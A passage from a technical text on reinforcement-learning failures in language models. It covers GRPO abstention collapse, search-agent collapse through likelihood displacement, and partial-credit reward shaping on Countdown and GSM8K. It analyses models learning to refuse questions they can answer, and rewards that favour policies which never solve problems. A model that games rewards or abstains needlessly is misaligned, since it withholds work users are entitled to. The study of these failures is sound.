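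Che and colleagues prove a more general version for a four-parameter "head" that decides whether to answer from a signal of the model's confidence. If L is the average loss, then

c₁/(t · log² t) ≤ L(t) ≤ c₂/t,

where c₁ and c₂ are constants for a given run. The value of β has little effect on the timing when it is small.

The collapse depends on three conditions. Answering every question must lose score on average, the model must be able to abstain during training, and the questions must share a bounded readout. In such a readout, the head turns its signal into a number between 0 and 1 using the same few parameters for every question. If each question had its own v, the model would learn to answer the easy ones.

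The proof treats training as a smooth flow along the exact gradient. It also assumes that the KL penalty cancels at most half of the reward's effect, and that several other conditions hold, which a trainer can check during a run. The law holds only for a limited time, because the head slowly learns to favour questions worth answering. The time this recovery takes grows exponentially with how sharply the head must separate the questions.

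Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the loss falls roughly as 1/t² while groups usually contain several answers, then goes back to falling as about 1/t once most contain none. At that stage the size of λ, the penalty for a wrong answer, no longer matters. In a group of eight with seven abstentions, a single correct answer has an advantage of +2.65 and a single wrong one −2.65, whether λ is 1 or 9. Training then favours answering any question with q above 50%, although the rule with λ = 4.5 sets the threshold at 82%.

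Discarding uniform groups and sampling replacements does not prevent the collapse. Che and colleagues prove that it leaves the reward's expected effect per rollout unchanged. It also makes fewer updates from the same number of rollouts, so a KL penalty applied once per update becomes weaker.

### The collapse in trained models

Che and colleagues first trained only the four-parameter head, using a fixed signal from Qwen2.5-1.5B. In theory, the average update should shrink in proportion to the answer rate without GRPO's normalisation, and in proportion to the square root of the answer rate with normalisation. They measured an exponent of 0.951 without normalisation, against a prediction of 1, and 0.507 with it, against a prediction of 0.5.

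They then trained all the weights of the same model for 8,000 updates on short factual questions. The model initially answered four-fifths of the training questions correctly only 15% to 35% of the time, and the rest at least 90% of the time. Its first token had to be one of two symbols, meaning "answer" or "refuse", and a refusal ended the output.

Che and colleagues put the KL penalty in the reward, which Shah and colleagues found to be stable and to give the correct gradient. A faulty KL estimate is therefore unlikely to have caused the collapse. Che and colleagues also compared each rollout's reward with the average reward of the others without dividing by the standard deviation, so GRPO's normalisation was not responsible.

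On 500 held-out questions that the model could answer well, its median chance of answering fell from 100% to below 1% within ten updates, and was below 0.002% by the end. This happened with all three random seeds. When the model was forced to answer, its accuracy stayed between 94% and 97%.

In a control run for each seed, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions but kept the KL penalty on those questions. The median chance of answering the easy questions stayed at 100%, so the reward signal from the hard questions had caused the model to stop answering the easy ones.

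At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward gradient on a fixed test batch was exactly zero. The KL gradient for the decision to answer was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. In the control, the reward gradient had a size of 108.

Because the penalty is part of the reward, it also provides no signal in groups where every rollout abstains. Those rollouts consist of the same token and have the same KL value, so subtracting the group average leaves zero. In the multiplication runs, the penalty was in the loss instead and could still act on uniform groups.

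In contrast, a single run with the 7-billion-parameter model eventually recovered. Its median chance of answering started at about 56%, collapsed by step 10 and stayed near 0.01% for roughly 6,000 updates. By the end, the median had risen to 100%, although the mean reached only 65%. The theory allows for such a late recovery, but one run is not enough to tell how reliably it happens.

### How well one variable describes a full model

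The one-variable account correctly predicts the direction of the collapse and the loss of both gradients, but it predicts the timing less accurately. The median started at 100%, where σ'(v) is also close to zero, so v alone would have fallen slowly at first. The full model collapsed in ten updates, probably because updates on hard questions changed weights that the easy questions also used.

Che and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not cover an ordinary transformer, in which the same weights determine whether to answer and what to write. The full-model runs therefore support the mechanism more than the 1/t law. The evidence for that law comes from the proof, simulations and the small head. All the models were from the Qwen2.5 family, and the training questions were chosen so that answering them all would be a losing strategy. A model that can refuse in many phrases, instead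 of with one token, might behave differently.

### Similar runs with and without a collapse

A model can collapse into always abstaining, or recover from near-total abstention, without a KL penalty. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, used the same scoring rule without a KL penalty to train the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 on logic puzzles. With λ = 20, the model learned to always abstain. With λ = 10, it abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80, but on only 10% by step 300. Early answers often exceeded the length limit, which was penalised half as much as a wrong answer, so answering may have become worthwhile as the model learned to finish within the limit.

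A model's starting accuracy is a rough guide to which penalties will make it collapse. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on grade-school mathematics. At the start, the model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered. With this accuracy as q, the break-even penalty for a wrong answer, q/(1 − q), was about 2.3. Two runs with a penalty λ near 9 collapsed, but one with λ near 3, also above break-even, kept answering.

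Bottman and Oblomkov describe such cases as a race, in which a model can avoid collapse if its accuracy rises quickly enough before it stops answering. They tested this idea more directly on logic problems, where a model first trained under a more generous reward did better under a harsh one. By analogy, a trainer could start with a small λ and raise it as accuracy improves, though they did not test that schedule on abstention.

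With a penalty of 1, some models have learned always to abstain and others have not. *TruthRL* (2025) reports fewer false answers without runaway abstention. Che and colleagues suggest that its training data may have included enough answerable questions, and GRPO's normalisation does not change a penalty that is already 1. However, *KARL* (2026) reports that models trained with the same three rewards often came to abstain on every question. Every response in a group then received the same reward, so learning stopped. A small penalty therefore does not reliably prevent collapse if the model is usually wrong.

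### Changing the KL or changing the task

The gradient of the forward KL stays near −0.95 however rarely the model answers. Che and colleagues call this direction the reverse KL, but Li and colleagues use the standard name, forward KL. They derive the effect of this penalty but do not train a model with it.

In the one-variable example with β = 0.01, the forward KL would stop the answer rate from falling below about 0.4%. The model would still answer occasionally, so it could keep learning from those answers. But the penalty would not restore the original 95% rate, and it would push the model towards answering hard and easy questions alike.

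On average, GRPO's usual KL estimate has the same gradient as the forward KL, but sampling makes this less useful. At v = −8, only about one rollout in 3,000 is an answer. That rollout has a KL gradient of about −2,800 before multiplication by β, while the others contribute almost nothing. A trainer could avoid these rare, large updates by calculating the forward KL directly from the probabilities of the two symbols.

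Forward KL can also hurt performance on other tasks. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* found that reverse KL worked better than forward KL for training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, probably because forward KL kept entropy too high.

Che and colleagues' own repair removes abstention from training. The model must answer every question, and a separate output gives its confidence, c, between 0 and 1. If Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

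αY + 1 − (Y − c)².

The average gradient with respect to c is 2(q − c). If the model is right 95% of the time but reports 5% confidence, the gradient is +1.8, so an extreme report does not weaken the correction. After training, the system abstains whenever c is below the chosen threshold, which is 82% for λ = 4.5.

The weight α must be greater than 1 to make accuracy worthwhile. Without the first term, a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence scores 0.79 on average. It could score 1 by always being wrong and reporting zero confidence.

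With α = 2, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's coverage (the share of questions it answers after applying the threshold) rose from 47% to between 78% and 81%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. In a single run, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 98% coverage and 94% accuracy.

Unlike forward KL, this method teaches the model which questions are worth answering. However, a small linear head computed the confidence from the model's internal state, rather than the model writing it in words. If the model had to sample its confidence as a token, the gradient would again contain a factor that can vanish at extreme probabilities.

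## Search agents whose reward rises and then falls to zero

The abstaining model narrowed to one output within ten updates. Search agents, which look things up before they answer, can instead improve for over a hundred training steps and then break down until every answer fails. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, saw this in all four Qwen models they trained with GRPO, despite a small KL penalty. They attribute the breakdown to an early fall in the probability of correct answers. Their measurements show that this fall comes first, but not that it causes the breakdown.

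### The task and the order of events

Each prompt is a factual question. The model reasons in text, writes a search query and receives three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. It can then search again or answer, within a limit of three turns. A program checks only the final answer, and the tests require an exact match. Every token the model writes, in every turn, gets the same advantage. The passages stay in the context, but training does not update the model on their tokens.

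The models were Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters, each in base and instruction-tuned versions. Each model wrote five answers to each question, and the KL coefficient β was 0.001.

In the run that Deng, Li and colleagues describe in most detail, the reward rose early while the probability of correct answers barely changed. From about step 60 to step 120, that probability fell slowly, but the reward kept rising and the gradients stayed steady. After step 120, the probability dropped sharply, the gradients surged and the reward began to fall. All four models collapsed within 300 steps.

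Reward can rise while the measured likelihood of correct answers falls, because the success probability p is the total over all correct answers, whereas the measurement tracks particular wordings. If a policy spreads over ten times as many correct wordings, each can be a fifth as likely as before while p doubles. Entropy is consistent with this explanation, since in both 3-billion-parameter models it rose slowly and then sharply before the collapse, as in the breakdowns that YSS and colleagues recorded.

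### How an update can make a right answer less likely

Deng, Li and colleagues call the underlying problem lazy likelihood displacement, in which an update that should make correct answers more likely raises their probability only slightly, or lowers it.

One training question asked who won the 2015 grand final of the NRL, an Australian rugby league competition. Two of the model's answers used almost the same search query and received almost the same passages. The one that ended with "North Queensland Cowboys" passed, while the one that ended with "North Queensland" failed.

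If a group contained only one right and one wrong answer, and both began with the same tokens, their advantages of +1 and −1 would cancel on those tokens. Training would make the right answer more likely only by raising the probability of its ending.

In a larger group, the update can make a good opening search less likely because most of the answers that share it fail. Suppose two of five answers pass, which gives each pass an advantage of +1.225 and each failure −0.816. One pass and all three failures share an opening, while the other pass starts with a different query. The net push on each shared token is 1.225 − 3 × 0.816, or about −1.22.

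The size of the loss depends on the model's confidence. Suppose each shared token is a choice between two options with its own adjustable score, and the model writes the shared option with probability q. The push changes that token's log-probability by

−1.22 · (1 − q)²

times the learning rate. One factor of 1 − q comes from the gradient, and the other from the effect of the score on the log-probability. The table assumes 20 shared tokens and a 25% chance of writing "Cowboys" after them. It leaves out the token at which the two queries part.

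| Probability of each shared token | Change from the opening | Change from the last word | Change for the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | −0.06 | +1.15 | +1.09 |
| 0.80 | −0.98 | +1.15 | +0.17 |
| 0.70 | −2.20 | +1.15 | −1.06 |

In the last row, an answer that passed becomes less likely. The example exaggerates the overlap, since four answers would rarely share the same 20 uncertain tokens. But because the same weights produce every answer, penalising a token in one context also affects similar tokens in similar contexts.

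Deng, Li and colleagues prove a theorem that covers this more general case. The harm that one token in a failing answer does to one token in a passing answer is proportional to the similarity between the network's hidden states (its internal summaries of the text so far) at the two tokens, multiplied by the similarity between its prediction errors there. A prediction error is a list with one entry for each token in the vocabulary. The entry is one minus the token's probability for the token written, and minus the token's probability for every other token, so all the entries are close to zero when the model is confident in the token it writes. The most harmful failing answers are therefore unlikely ones that resemble correct answers.

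Both conditions grew stronger during training. By step 140, about 60% of failing answers began with a search that returned the same passages as the search in a correct answer. After step 80, the model consistently assigned lower probability to failing answers than to passing ones. Search results also made the model's predictions of the next token less certain, and more rounds of searching lowered the probability of its text further.

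Deng, Li and colleagues measured displacement directly. They took a 3-billion-parameter model at different stages of training, made one GRPO update on a single question, and checked how the likelihood of the correct answers to that question changed. They repeated this on up to 50 questions, leaving out uniform groups. Between steps 120 and 140, the update made the correct answers less likely on more than half of the questions.

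A milder form occurs without tools. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, ran the same one-update test on mathematics problems with models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. On the worst-affected problems, the correct answers gained several times as much when training used only the passes as when it also used the failures. The failures on these problems were often nearly right, or had the right answer in the wrong format.

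Ignoring failures is still a poor remedy. It lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model's average benchmark score by 1.3%, and on some problems the correct answers gained less probability without the penalties. Deng, Ren and colleagues instead reduce the penalty only on the tokens in failing answers that most harm correct ones. This improved on GRPO in models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

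### From falling probability to breakdown

Unlikely tokens produce larger gradients. Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleTIR*, show that the gradient with respect to the model's scores at one position is proportional to

√(1 − 2P + S),

where P is the probability of the token written and S is the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible tokens. With only two possible tokens, the expression is 0.07 when P is 0.95, 0.71 when P is 0.5 and 1.40 when P is 0.01. A very unlikely token can therefore push about 20 times as hard as one the model was confident of.

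Deng, Li and colleagues call the result a "death spiral". An update lowers the probability of correct answers and of text like them. The next batch then contains less likely tokens, which have larger prediction errors and do more harm. Clipping only partly protects against this, because it doesn't limit some of the updates that make failing answers less likely.

Late in training, but before the reward fell to zero, some answers turned into nonsense. When asked for the main character of *Green Eggs and Ham*, the model wrote a long string of unrelated words, searched only after receiving an automatic message that its output was invalid, and then answered wrongly. Such an answer is long and unlikely, so it adds many large terms to the update.

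### A penalty that acts only on falling probabilities

The proposed remedy, LLDS, adds a term to the loss:

L = L_GRPO + λ · L_LLDS.

For each token, the trainer compares the log-probability under the current policy with the log-probability under the policy before the update. If a turn's total log-probability has fallen, the trainer adds up the decreases for individual tokens, ignoring any increases, to get the penalty before averaging. For example, if the log-probabilities of three tokens change by −0.3, +0.1 and −0.1, the total falls by 0.3 and the penalty before averaging is 0.4. If the middle change were +0.5, the total would rise and there would be no penalty. The penalty applies to passing answers and to all answers in groups where every answer got the same result, including groups where every answer failed.

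In a 3-billion-parameter model, training collapsed around step 200 with λ = 0 and around step 220 with λ = 0.01. With λ = 0.2 it remained stable for the 500 steps shown. The next table gives the average exact-match score on seven question-answering benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with LLDS |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B base | 31.2% | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B instruct | 33.6% | 44.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 35.0% | 48.0% |
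| Qwen2.5-7B instruct | 39.6% | 48.3% |

The GRPO scores come from the best checkpoints before collapse in an earlier project, Search-R1, so the collapse does not lower them. However, the runs being compared differ in more than the penalty.

Having a penalty mattered more than its exact form. When Deng, Li and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter base model on single-search questions only, GRPO without the penalty scored 30.3%. Penalising every token whose likelihood fell gave 32.1%, penalising those tokens only in answers that had become less likely overall gave 32.3%, and the turn-by-turn version gave 33.2%.

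Even when training was stable, this base model did not learn to search more than once per question. Deng, Li and colleagues then reduced the penalty on the final answer's tokens to discourage the model from answering too early. The model began to search more than twice per question, and its score after training on both kinds of question rose from 36.0% to 44.0%.

### Why the KL penalty did not help

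The KL penalty was probably too weak to matter. With GRPO's usual KL estimate, a token that has fallen to a tenth of its reference probability gets an upward push of 9β. At β = 0.001 that is 0.009, against a push of about 1 from the reward. LLDS with λ = 0.01 gives a falling token a push of roughly the same size as the KL penalty's, and it delayed the collapse by only about 20 steps, while the LLDS setting that worked was 20 times stronger.

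A larger β might also have prevented the collapse, but Deng, Li and colleagues did not vary it. A strong penalty towards the starting model could also undo learning, whereas LLDS compares the policy only with a recent version of itself and never penalises a rise in probability. The penalty towards the rollout policy that stabilised Kaddour's string-reversal runs also uses a recent version as its reference, and neither penalty affects the first update from a batch. The search runs split each batch into two, so LLDS could affect only the second update.

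The success of LLDS gives only limited support to the proposed mechanism, because any penalty that limits sudden changes in the policy might prevent a breakdown, whatever started it. Comparing LLDS with an equally strong KL penalty towards the rollout policy would show whether targeting falling probabilities matters.

### Two rival explanations

One alternative explanation is a mismatch between the program that generates rollouts and the program that computes gradients. The two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, so the policy that generated the data differs slightly from the policy that the trainer updates. *When Speed Kills Stability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes four failed GRPO runs with a 14-billion-parameter tool-using model to this mismatch. The gradients in those runs exploded after a period of stable learning.

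Some of these runs made only one update per batch, so repeated use of old data cannot be a general explanation. Displacement remains possible, since Deng, Li and colleagues measured it after single updates. Liu, Li and colleagues have since revised their post to limit its claims to the runs that support them.

Li and Liu (2025) distinguish two effects of a mismatch: bias, which pushes the model towards the wrong solution, and variance, which can stop learning. A trainer can correct the bias by weighting each answer by the ratio of the probabilities the two programs give it, but small differences between token probabilities multiply across the answer. If one program gives each of 500 tokens a probability 1% higher than the other does, the ratio for the whole answer is about 145. One remedy is to discard answers whose ratios are too extreme, and DeepSeek-V3.2 uses a version of this.

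The mismatch may also grow during training. *Beyond Precision* (2026) finds that its size depends on the current weights and that smaller updates suppress it. This makes the explanations harder to separate, because a penalty such as LLDS could work by keeping the policy away from regions where the two programs' outputs differ.

Xue, Zheng and colleagues instead attribute the collapse to tool output. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to solve mathematics problems by writing and running Python code. Training was smooth when the model had one turn, but with several turns the gradients spiked and performance collapsed. They argue that program output looks unlike the text the model learned from, so the model becomes less certain after reading it and writes unlikely tokens more often. These tokens produce large gradients. They also become part of the context for the next turn, which makes the problem worse.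 In one example, the model wrote nonsense in its fourth turn.

SimpleTIR addresses this problem by filtering out answers that contain "void turns", a common symptom in which a turn has neither a complete block of code nor a final answer. If an answer has even one void turn, the whole answer is left out of the update. With this filter, training was stable and the 7-billion-parameter model reached 50.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 22.1% for a baseline that could not run code. Filtering out answers with very unlikely tokens or extreme probability ratios did not stabilise training.

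In both this account and displacement, tool output leads to unlikely tokens, and a failure late in an answer penalises good early turns. But Xue, Zheng and colleagues treat tool output as the main source of the unlikely tokens, whereas Deng, Li and colleagues treat it as one factor that makes displacement worse. In the search runs, the model's first turn lost probability faster than its second. Tool output cannot directly explain this, because the model wrote its first turn before seeing any search results. Answer length and the frequency of valid searches stayed nearly constant while entropy rose, so neither explains the rise. A void-turn filter would keep the failing "North Queensland" answer because it was well formed.

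Deng, Li and colleagues argue that neither rival explanation accounts for PPO's greater stability on the same kind of task, since PPO receives the same tool output and runs on similar software. This is a useful objection, but displacement alone does not explain PPO's stability either, because PPO also penalises failing answers. PPO's second network can give different tokens different advantages, so it may avoid penalising a good search that precedes a bad ending. PPO may also learn more slowly and so take longer to reach the unstable stage.

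To help separate the three suspected causes, a trainer could log the gap between the rollout and training programs' probabilities, the probability of text written after tool output, and the probability of a fixed set of correct first searches in one run, and see which changes first. A stronger test would use software that gives identical probabilities for rollouts and training, which the developers of vLLM, a widely used rollout program, have demonstrated. If search agents still collapsed, the mismatch could not be a necessary cause.

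### A practitioner's log of a 4-billion-parameter search agent

Verma trained Qwen3-4B with LoRA on a similar task, using a fixed Wikipedia index. The first run failed with entropy falling rather than rising, and Verma tried to control the entropy in later runs.

| Run | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| v1 | No entropy control | Entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps, and learning stalled |
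| v2 | Large entropy bonus | Entropy exploded and the output became noise |
| v3 | Smaller entropy bonus | No stable level |
| v4 | Higher upper clipping limit | Entropy collapsed later |
| v5 | Clip-Cov, with a combined reward | Entropy eased from about 0.73 towards 0.64 by step 750 |

Verma argues that a fixed bonus cannot work because the pressure towards low entropy changes during training. A bonus that balances it at step 50 may be too weak at step 200 or too strong at step 400.

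Clip-Cov acts on individual tokens instead. For each token it computes

(p − average p) · (A − average A),

where p is the token's probability and A its advantage. The result is large and positive when training is about to reinforce a choice that is already nearly certain. If the average probability is 0.6 and the average advantage is 0, a token with p = 0.99 and an advantage of 2.65 scores about 1.03. A token with p = 0.2 in the same answer scores −1.06. The trainer removes a small share of the high-scoring tokens from the update, in v5 about one token in 5,000. That run also set the entropy bonus to zero and the upper clipping limit to 1.28.

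It is unclear from the log whether Clip-Cov prevented the collapse, because a separate run with the same v5 reward but without Clip-Cov also avoided it, although its accuracy fluctuated. The v5 reward was based on both word overlap with the reference answer and several measures of search behaviour, so it was not pass-or-fail. This reward may have prevented the collapse, while Clip-Cov made progress steadier.

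The log also does not isolate the effect of a KL penalty. The settings printed for v5 include no KL coefficient. In a related project, Verma trained a 14-billion-parameter coding agent on a pass-or-fail reward, and its entropy collapsed within about 30 steps. The next run did not collapse, but it added both Clip-Cov and a KL penalty, so their effects cannot be separated.

The accuracy figures are also uncertain. At step 750, v5 scored 66.7% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, but the test used only about 36 questions, so the margin of error is about 16 percentage points either way. Two later tests with 500 questions gave 55.6% and 44.0%, and Verma has not resolved the difference. According to the book, the evidence supports ranking v5 as the best of the five runs but does not establish its exact score.

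Verma also suggests using the number of turns per question as an early warning. In four later runs that scored each part of the reward separately, this number spiked about 15 steps before the reward fell. Verma recommends saving a checkpoint and intervening when it exceeds 1.5 times its usual level. This check might have missed the collapse that Deng, Li and colleagues studied, where the frequency of searches hardly changed. In that collapse, the probability of correct answers began to fall about 60 steps before the reward did.

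## Partial credit for small models: the Countdown puzzle and other shaped rewards

The search agents received no reward for an almost correct answer. Reward shaping adds partial credit or penalties to the pass-or-fail score. Partial credit can produce a gradient for a group in which every answer fails, but a model may learn to collect it without solving more problems. Shaped rewards have raised accuracy in some small-model runs and lowered it in others, and most of the comparisons used one run per setting.

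### The puzzle and two ways to score it

In Countdown, the prompt gives three or four numbers and a target. The model has to reach the target by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using each number exactly once. For example, 20, 21, 31 and 67 make 98 through (21 − 20) × 31 + 67. A program checks an answer by evaluating the expression.

A strictly binary score is 1 for a correct expression and 0 for anything else. In 2026, students on Stanford's reinforcement learning course, CS224R, trained small models on this puzzle. Their standard reward also gave 0.1 to a wrong answer in the right format. One student added a bonus for closeness, so that a valid but wrong expression with value v and target T earned

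0.1 + 0.08 / (1 + |v − T|).

| Answer | Value | Binary score | Standard reward | Closeness reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (21 − 20) × 31 + 67 | 98 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 67 + 31 + 20 − 21 | 97 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.140 |
| 67 + 21 + 20 − 31 | 77 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.104 |
| (21 − 20) × 67 − 31 | 36 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.101 |
| No answer in the required tags | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Numerical closeness is a poor guide to progress here. The expression worth 36 contains the step that solves the puzzle, making 1 from 21 and 20, and only needs its last minus sign changed to a plus. The expression worth 97 uses only addition and subtraction, which cannot reach 98 because the four numbers have an odd total and changing signs never makes it even.

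### Why partial credit restores a gradient

Suppose all eight answers in a group fail, with seven evaluating to 77 and one to 97. Under the binary score, every advantage is zero. Under the closeness reward, GRPO gives the near miss an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others −0.38. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, these are the same advantages it would give one correct answer and seven wrong ones under the binary score.

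Most of the students used RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which subtracts the average reward of the other answers in the group and does not divide by the standard deviation. It also gives no update when all the rewards are equal. In this example, RLOO gives the near miss an advantage of +0.036, while a correct answer in its place would get +0.896, about 25 times as much. GRPO does divide by the standard deviation, so it can give a slightly better failure about the same advantage as a success.

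Once every answer has the right format, credit for formatting stops helping, because all the answers in a failed group get the same reward again. Credit for an answer's content keeps distinguishing between failures for longer. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) applies it to rewriting search questions, a task where all eight rewrites earned nothing in 18% of groups under a binary reward. Its graded reward can rank two failed rewrites if only one recovers the key entity.

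### Four student projects on one small model

All four projects used reinforcement learning to train the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 after supervised training on worked examples. The table compares each project's baseline with one modified version. The scores count only correct expressions, so partial credit does not inflate them.

| Change tested | Algorithm | KL coefficient β | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
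|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problems first | GRPO | 0 | about 66% → 71.6% | not given → 86.0% |
| Closeness reward | RLOO | 0.05 | 41.2% → 50.4% | 63.6% → 62.0% |
| Penalty for giving no answer | RLOO | 0.001 | 56.3% → 49.1% | 73.9% → 69.0% |
| Teacher's guidance and more entropy | RLOO plus distillation | 0.001 in the baseline | 59.8% → 68.0% | 74.0% → 84.0% |

The students who tried easy problems first call an all-fail start a "stable fixed point". The update does leave the policy unchanged there, but the point is stable in the usual sense only with a KL penalty, which pulls the policy back after a chance movement. These runs had no KL penalty (β = 0), so a lucky success could still have started learning. The warmed-up model was also well above an all-fail start, since ordinary GRPO reached about 66%.

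Their trainer began with the easiest quarter of the problems and added another quarter whenever the average reward in a batch passed 0.6. This helped GRPO, but the same schedule with RLOO left the model worse than before reinforcement learning. The model wrote reasoning and answer tags in endless loops, which the students blame on the 0.1 credit for formatting. But that credit alone could not raise the average reward above 0.1, and the run received more reward than ordinary RLOO throughout training, so most of its reward must have come from correct answers to easy problems. In the example they print, the model finds the right answer before it starts to loop.

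The closeness reward has the clearest positive result, a gain of nine points in pass@1, but its baseline was weak. Even with the bonus, the model scored below the ordinary RLOO runs in the other three projects, which reached 56% to 63%. Those runs used groups of eight and a β of 0.001 or less, while the closeness-reward run used groups of four and a β of 0.05. Partial credit may have made up for the small groups, in which all answers more often get the same pass-or-fail reward.

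The student who designed this reward attributes the flat pass@16 to narrowing, because the trained model opened its answers with nearly the same words each time. But entropy ended higher with the closeness reward (about 0.2) than without it (0.15), which does not support a simple version of this explanation. The KL divergence from the starting model also stayed lower with the closeness reward, peaking at 0.18 instead of 0.48.

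### A baseline that had not collapsed

Gupta, in *Where RLOO Stops on Countdown*, tested whether uniform groups caused training to level off. Uniform groups made up about 28% of all groups throughout the run, but their contents changed. At the start, 27% of all groups consisted entirely of wrong answers in the right format. By the end, only 1% did, and 24% consisted entirely of correct answers, so most uniform groups were on problems the model had learned.

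A closeness reward can distinguish between answers that are all wrong and all well formatted. By these figures, it would have given a new signal to at most 27% of groups at the start of this run and 1% at the end.

Another failure, giving no answer, rose from 2% to 26% of rollouts during training. Nearly all of these rollouts reached the 1,024-token limit while still trying combinations. Gupta changed the reward for giving no answer from 0 to −0.1. The share without an answer fell to 14%, but the model mostly gave wrong answers instead. Correct rollouts fell from 54% to 48% in training, and pass@1 on the test fell by 7.2 points.

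Gupta also tried an easy-first schedule, higher sampling temperatures and further supervised training on the model's own successes, but none of these raised pass@1. Doubling the token limit when testing the baseline lowered pass@1 by 8.6 points. This is odd because a higher limit should not spoil a finished answer, unless the model goes on to write another one. The test does not show whether training with a higher limit would help.

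Gupta ran the baseline twice and each change only once. The two baseline runs differed by up to about five points on these measures. The drop from the no-answer penalty is larger than that difference, but one more seed could change the conclusion.

Of 50 test problems, 11 were never solved in 320 attempts across five trained models, and all 11 require multiplication or division. Of the 23 problems that every model solved at least half the time, 22 can be solved using only addition and subtraction. On the puzzle with target 98, the model kept rearranging sums that came to 97 or 99, the wrong answers to which a closeness reward gives the highest score.

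### Restoring variety with a teacher

Gupta calls this boundary a "capability ceiling", but another project got past part of it with a model of the same size. In that project, RLOO first raised pass@1 from 35.4% to 59.8%, while pass@16 fell from 80.0% to 74.0%. The team then added guidance from a 7-billion-parameter teacher trained on the same puzzle. The student model wrote its own answers, and the trainer compared the student's probabilities with the teacher's at every token.

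This comparison is a forward KL with the teacher as the target, and it serves a different purpose from a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. It penalises the student for giving low probability to tokens that are plausible under the teacher, so it provides a gradient even when every answer fails. With this guidance, pass@1 reached 64.0% and pass@16 reached 78.0%.

The students then trained for another 150 steps with a tenfold entropy bonus and softened probabilities in the comparison. Pass@1 rose to 68.0% and pass@16 to 84.0%. The model now solved the puzzle with target 98 in three of 16 attempts, using the trick of making a 1. The second gain in pass@16 was three of the 50 test problems in a single run, and the extra training could explain some of it.

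The same students tried adding a reward bonus for using a calculator. The model never called the calculator when the bonus was 0.05 or 0.15. At 0.30 it called it on every problem, and pass@8 fell from 66% to 42%. Using the calculator did not help because the hard part of Countdown is finding the right combination rather than doing the arithmetic.

### When shaping leaves the best policy unchanged

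Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe in general. Each state s gets a potential Φ(s), a number for how promising it is. A move from state s to state s′ then earns an extra

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where the discount factor γ is 1 if later rewards count as much as immediate ones. For a language model, a state is the text so far and a move adds one token.

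With γ = 1, the extra rewards for a whole answer add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(end) − Φ(last)] = Φ(end) − Φ(s₀).

The intermediate potentials cancel in the sum. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that in tasks that end, the potential of every final state must be zero. The total is then −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the prompt. Every policy's average reward therefore shifts by the same amount, and their ranking stays the same.

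In lecture slides on the theorem, Klassen (2016) describes a 1998 experiment that shows what can go wrong without this form. A simulated cyclist earned a reward for riding towards a goal but lost nothing for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles near the starting point. A potential would have taken away for each retreat exactly what it gave for each advance. Language models can exploit repeated bonuses in a similar way, and *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that rewards given at every step can favour longer attempts.

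The theorem's guarantee applies only if the shaping adds the same total to every answer to a given prompt. The student cites potential-based shaping as an inspiration, but the guarantee does not cover the closeness reward, which gives 0.140 to an answer that evaluates to 97 and 0.104 to one that evaluates to 77.

Potential-based shaping could not have replaced this partial credit. It adds the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt, and GRPO and RLOO remove that constant when they subtract the average. If every answer in a group fails, their rewards therefore stay equal. With whole-answer rewards, any partial credit that separates those failed answers loses the guarantee that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

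Potentials are more useful to algorithms that learn a separate value for each state and action. Wiewiora (2011) proved that, for several such algorithms, potential-based shaping produces the same updates as starting with better initial values.

A weaker condition, that no wrong answer can outscore a correct one, still rules out some bad rewards. *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) designs its reward to meet this condition. The closeness reward meets it because a wrong answer earns less than 0.18 and every correct one earns 1. Without a KL penalty, a policy that always passes therefore still has the highest possible average reward, and the best policy is unchanged if the model can reach it. This is consistent with the theorem, which requires the potential form only when nothing more is known about the task.

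A small model may never reach such a policy, and the weaker condition does not guarantee that imperfect policies are ranked correctly. Suppose one policy passes 10% of the time and otherwise gives no answer, while another always misses the target by one. The first has an average closeness reward of 0.10 and the second 0.14, so training favours the policy that never passes.

A KL penalty limits how far the model can go in this direction. In the formula for the best policy on a prompt with no reachable correct answer, the difference between 0.140 and 0.104 becomes a factor of about two in favour of the near miss when β is 0.05, but more than 10^15 when β is 0.001.

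### A binary reward against a tiered one

The blog post *Binary Beats Tiered* compares the two kinds of reward on GSM8K's word problems. Its author trained the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with LoRA, first on worked solutions and then with GRPO. The tiered reward depended on the format and on

closeness = max(0, 1 − |answer − correct| / max(|correct|, 1)).

| Answer | Tiered reward | Binary reward |
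|---|---|---|
| Correct, right format | 8.0 | 1 |
| Correct, wrong format | 3.2 | 1 |
| Wrong, right format | 1.6 + 1.2 × closeness | 0 |
| Wrong, wrong format | 1.2 × closeness | 0 |
| No number | 0 | 0 |

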